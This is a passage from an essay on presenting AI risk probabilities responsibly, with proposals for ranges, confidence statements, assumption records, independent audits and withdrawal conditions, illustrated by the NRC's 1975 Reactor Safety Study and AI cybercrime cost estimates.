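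Narayanan and Kapoor oppose basing policy on probabilities of AI extinction, and they could accept all this without changing their minds. Without grounds for estimating a probability, nobody can justify calling it low. The consistent alternative to an unsupported number is to call the probability unknown, as Anterola and colleagues in effect do for biology.

### Ranges, records, auditors and expiry dates

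Researchers have proposed several ways to discourage readers from over-trusting a number. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) favours bands over single values. A band removes digits that nobody can defend, but its edges are arbitrary. With bands of 0.1% to 1% and 1% to 10%, estimates of 0.9% and 1.1% fall in different bands, while estimates of 1.1% and 9% fall in the same one.

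A range can also be too narrow because it reflects only some of the uncertainty. When Anterola and colleagues vary the worldwide cost of cybercrime, their $67.9 billion estimate becomes a range of $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion. If the number of extra attacks is also uncertain by a factor of three in each direction (an invented figure), the range widens to between $4.5 billion and $407 billion.

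Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) distinguish the probability that a judgment is true from the analyst's confidence in reaching it, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*. A risk modeller could report both, for example "1 in 1,000 a year, with no data on how many people would try". The note about missing data probably matters more than a range would, since the width of a range made so little impression on readers in the experiments.

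A public record of assumptions helps people who are willing to read it. Anterola and colleagues provide a good record in a table that separates inputs with outside evidence from their own assumptions and lists the evidence each would need. But someone who sees the $67.9 billion figure in a news story will not see the table. The NRC dealt with this problem by attaching the critique to every copy of the summary it sent out. Authors can't control copies like that now, but they can put the warning in the abstract, next to the number.

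Separating the people who build a model from those who audit it would probably have helped in the 1970s. The government's own regulatory staff reviewed a draft of the *Reactor Safety Study*. They thought it was optimistic about some of the consequences of an accident, but Muntzing, in *Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, reported that they were in "substantial agreement" that the risk was very low. Outsiders sent more than 1,800 pages of comments. In its press release, the NRC said the authors had considered all of them carefully, but Lewis and colleagues found that the authors had ignored or evaded some of the good ones.

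The NRC commissioned the review by Lewis and colleagues only in 1977, after Congressman Morris Udall complained about the study's summary. An audit before publication could have caught the problem two years earlier. Auditors also need a report they can follow, and Lewis and colleagues said the study's lack of clarity had crippled many attempts to review it. Auditors may also be only partly independent. Robert Budnitz, a member of the group, took a senior research post at the NRC a month before the group submitted its report.

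The statistician Andrea Saltelli and his colleagues suggest a method called sensitivity auditing, which extends sensitivity analysis to the way people use a model. The auditor looks for hidden assumptions, asks whether anyone has made the uncertainty look larger or smaller to suit an argument, and checks whether the modellers answered the right question. An auditor of the July 2026 proposal would quickly find that it compares a year of small crimes with a legal limit for single incidents. That finding would be useful, but it depends on the auditor's judgment, and an auditor who shares the modellers' assumptions may miss it.

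Modellers can also state in advance when they will withdraw a number. SaferAI, for example, based its estimates on two benchmarks, one of which was Cybench. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had rejected Cybench as an indicator because the best systems already scored about 93%. If SaferAI had announced that its estimates would lapse once a system scored 90% on Cybench, they would have lapsed without anyone having to show that they were wrong. The NRC had no such rule in 1975, and its number stood for more than three years.

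Withdrawing a number does not undo the decisions people have already made with it, so in 1979 the Commission also told its staff to find out how much past licensing decisions had relied on the study and whether that reliance was still justified.
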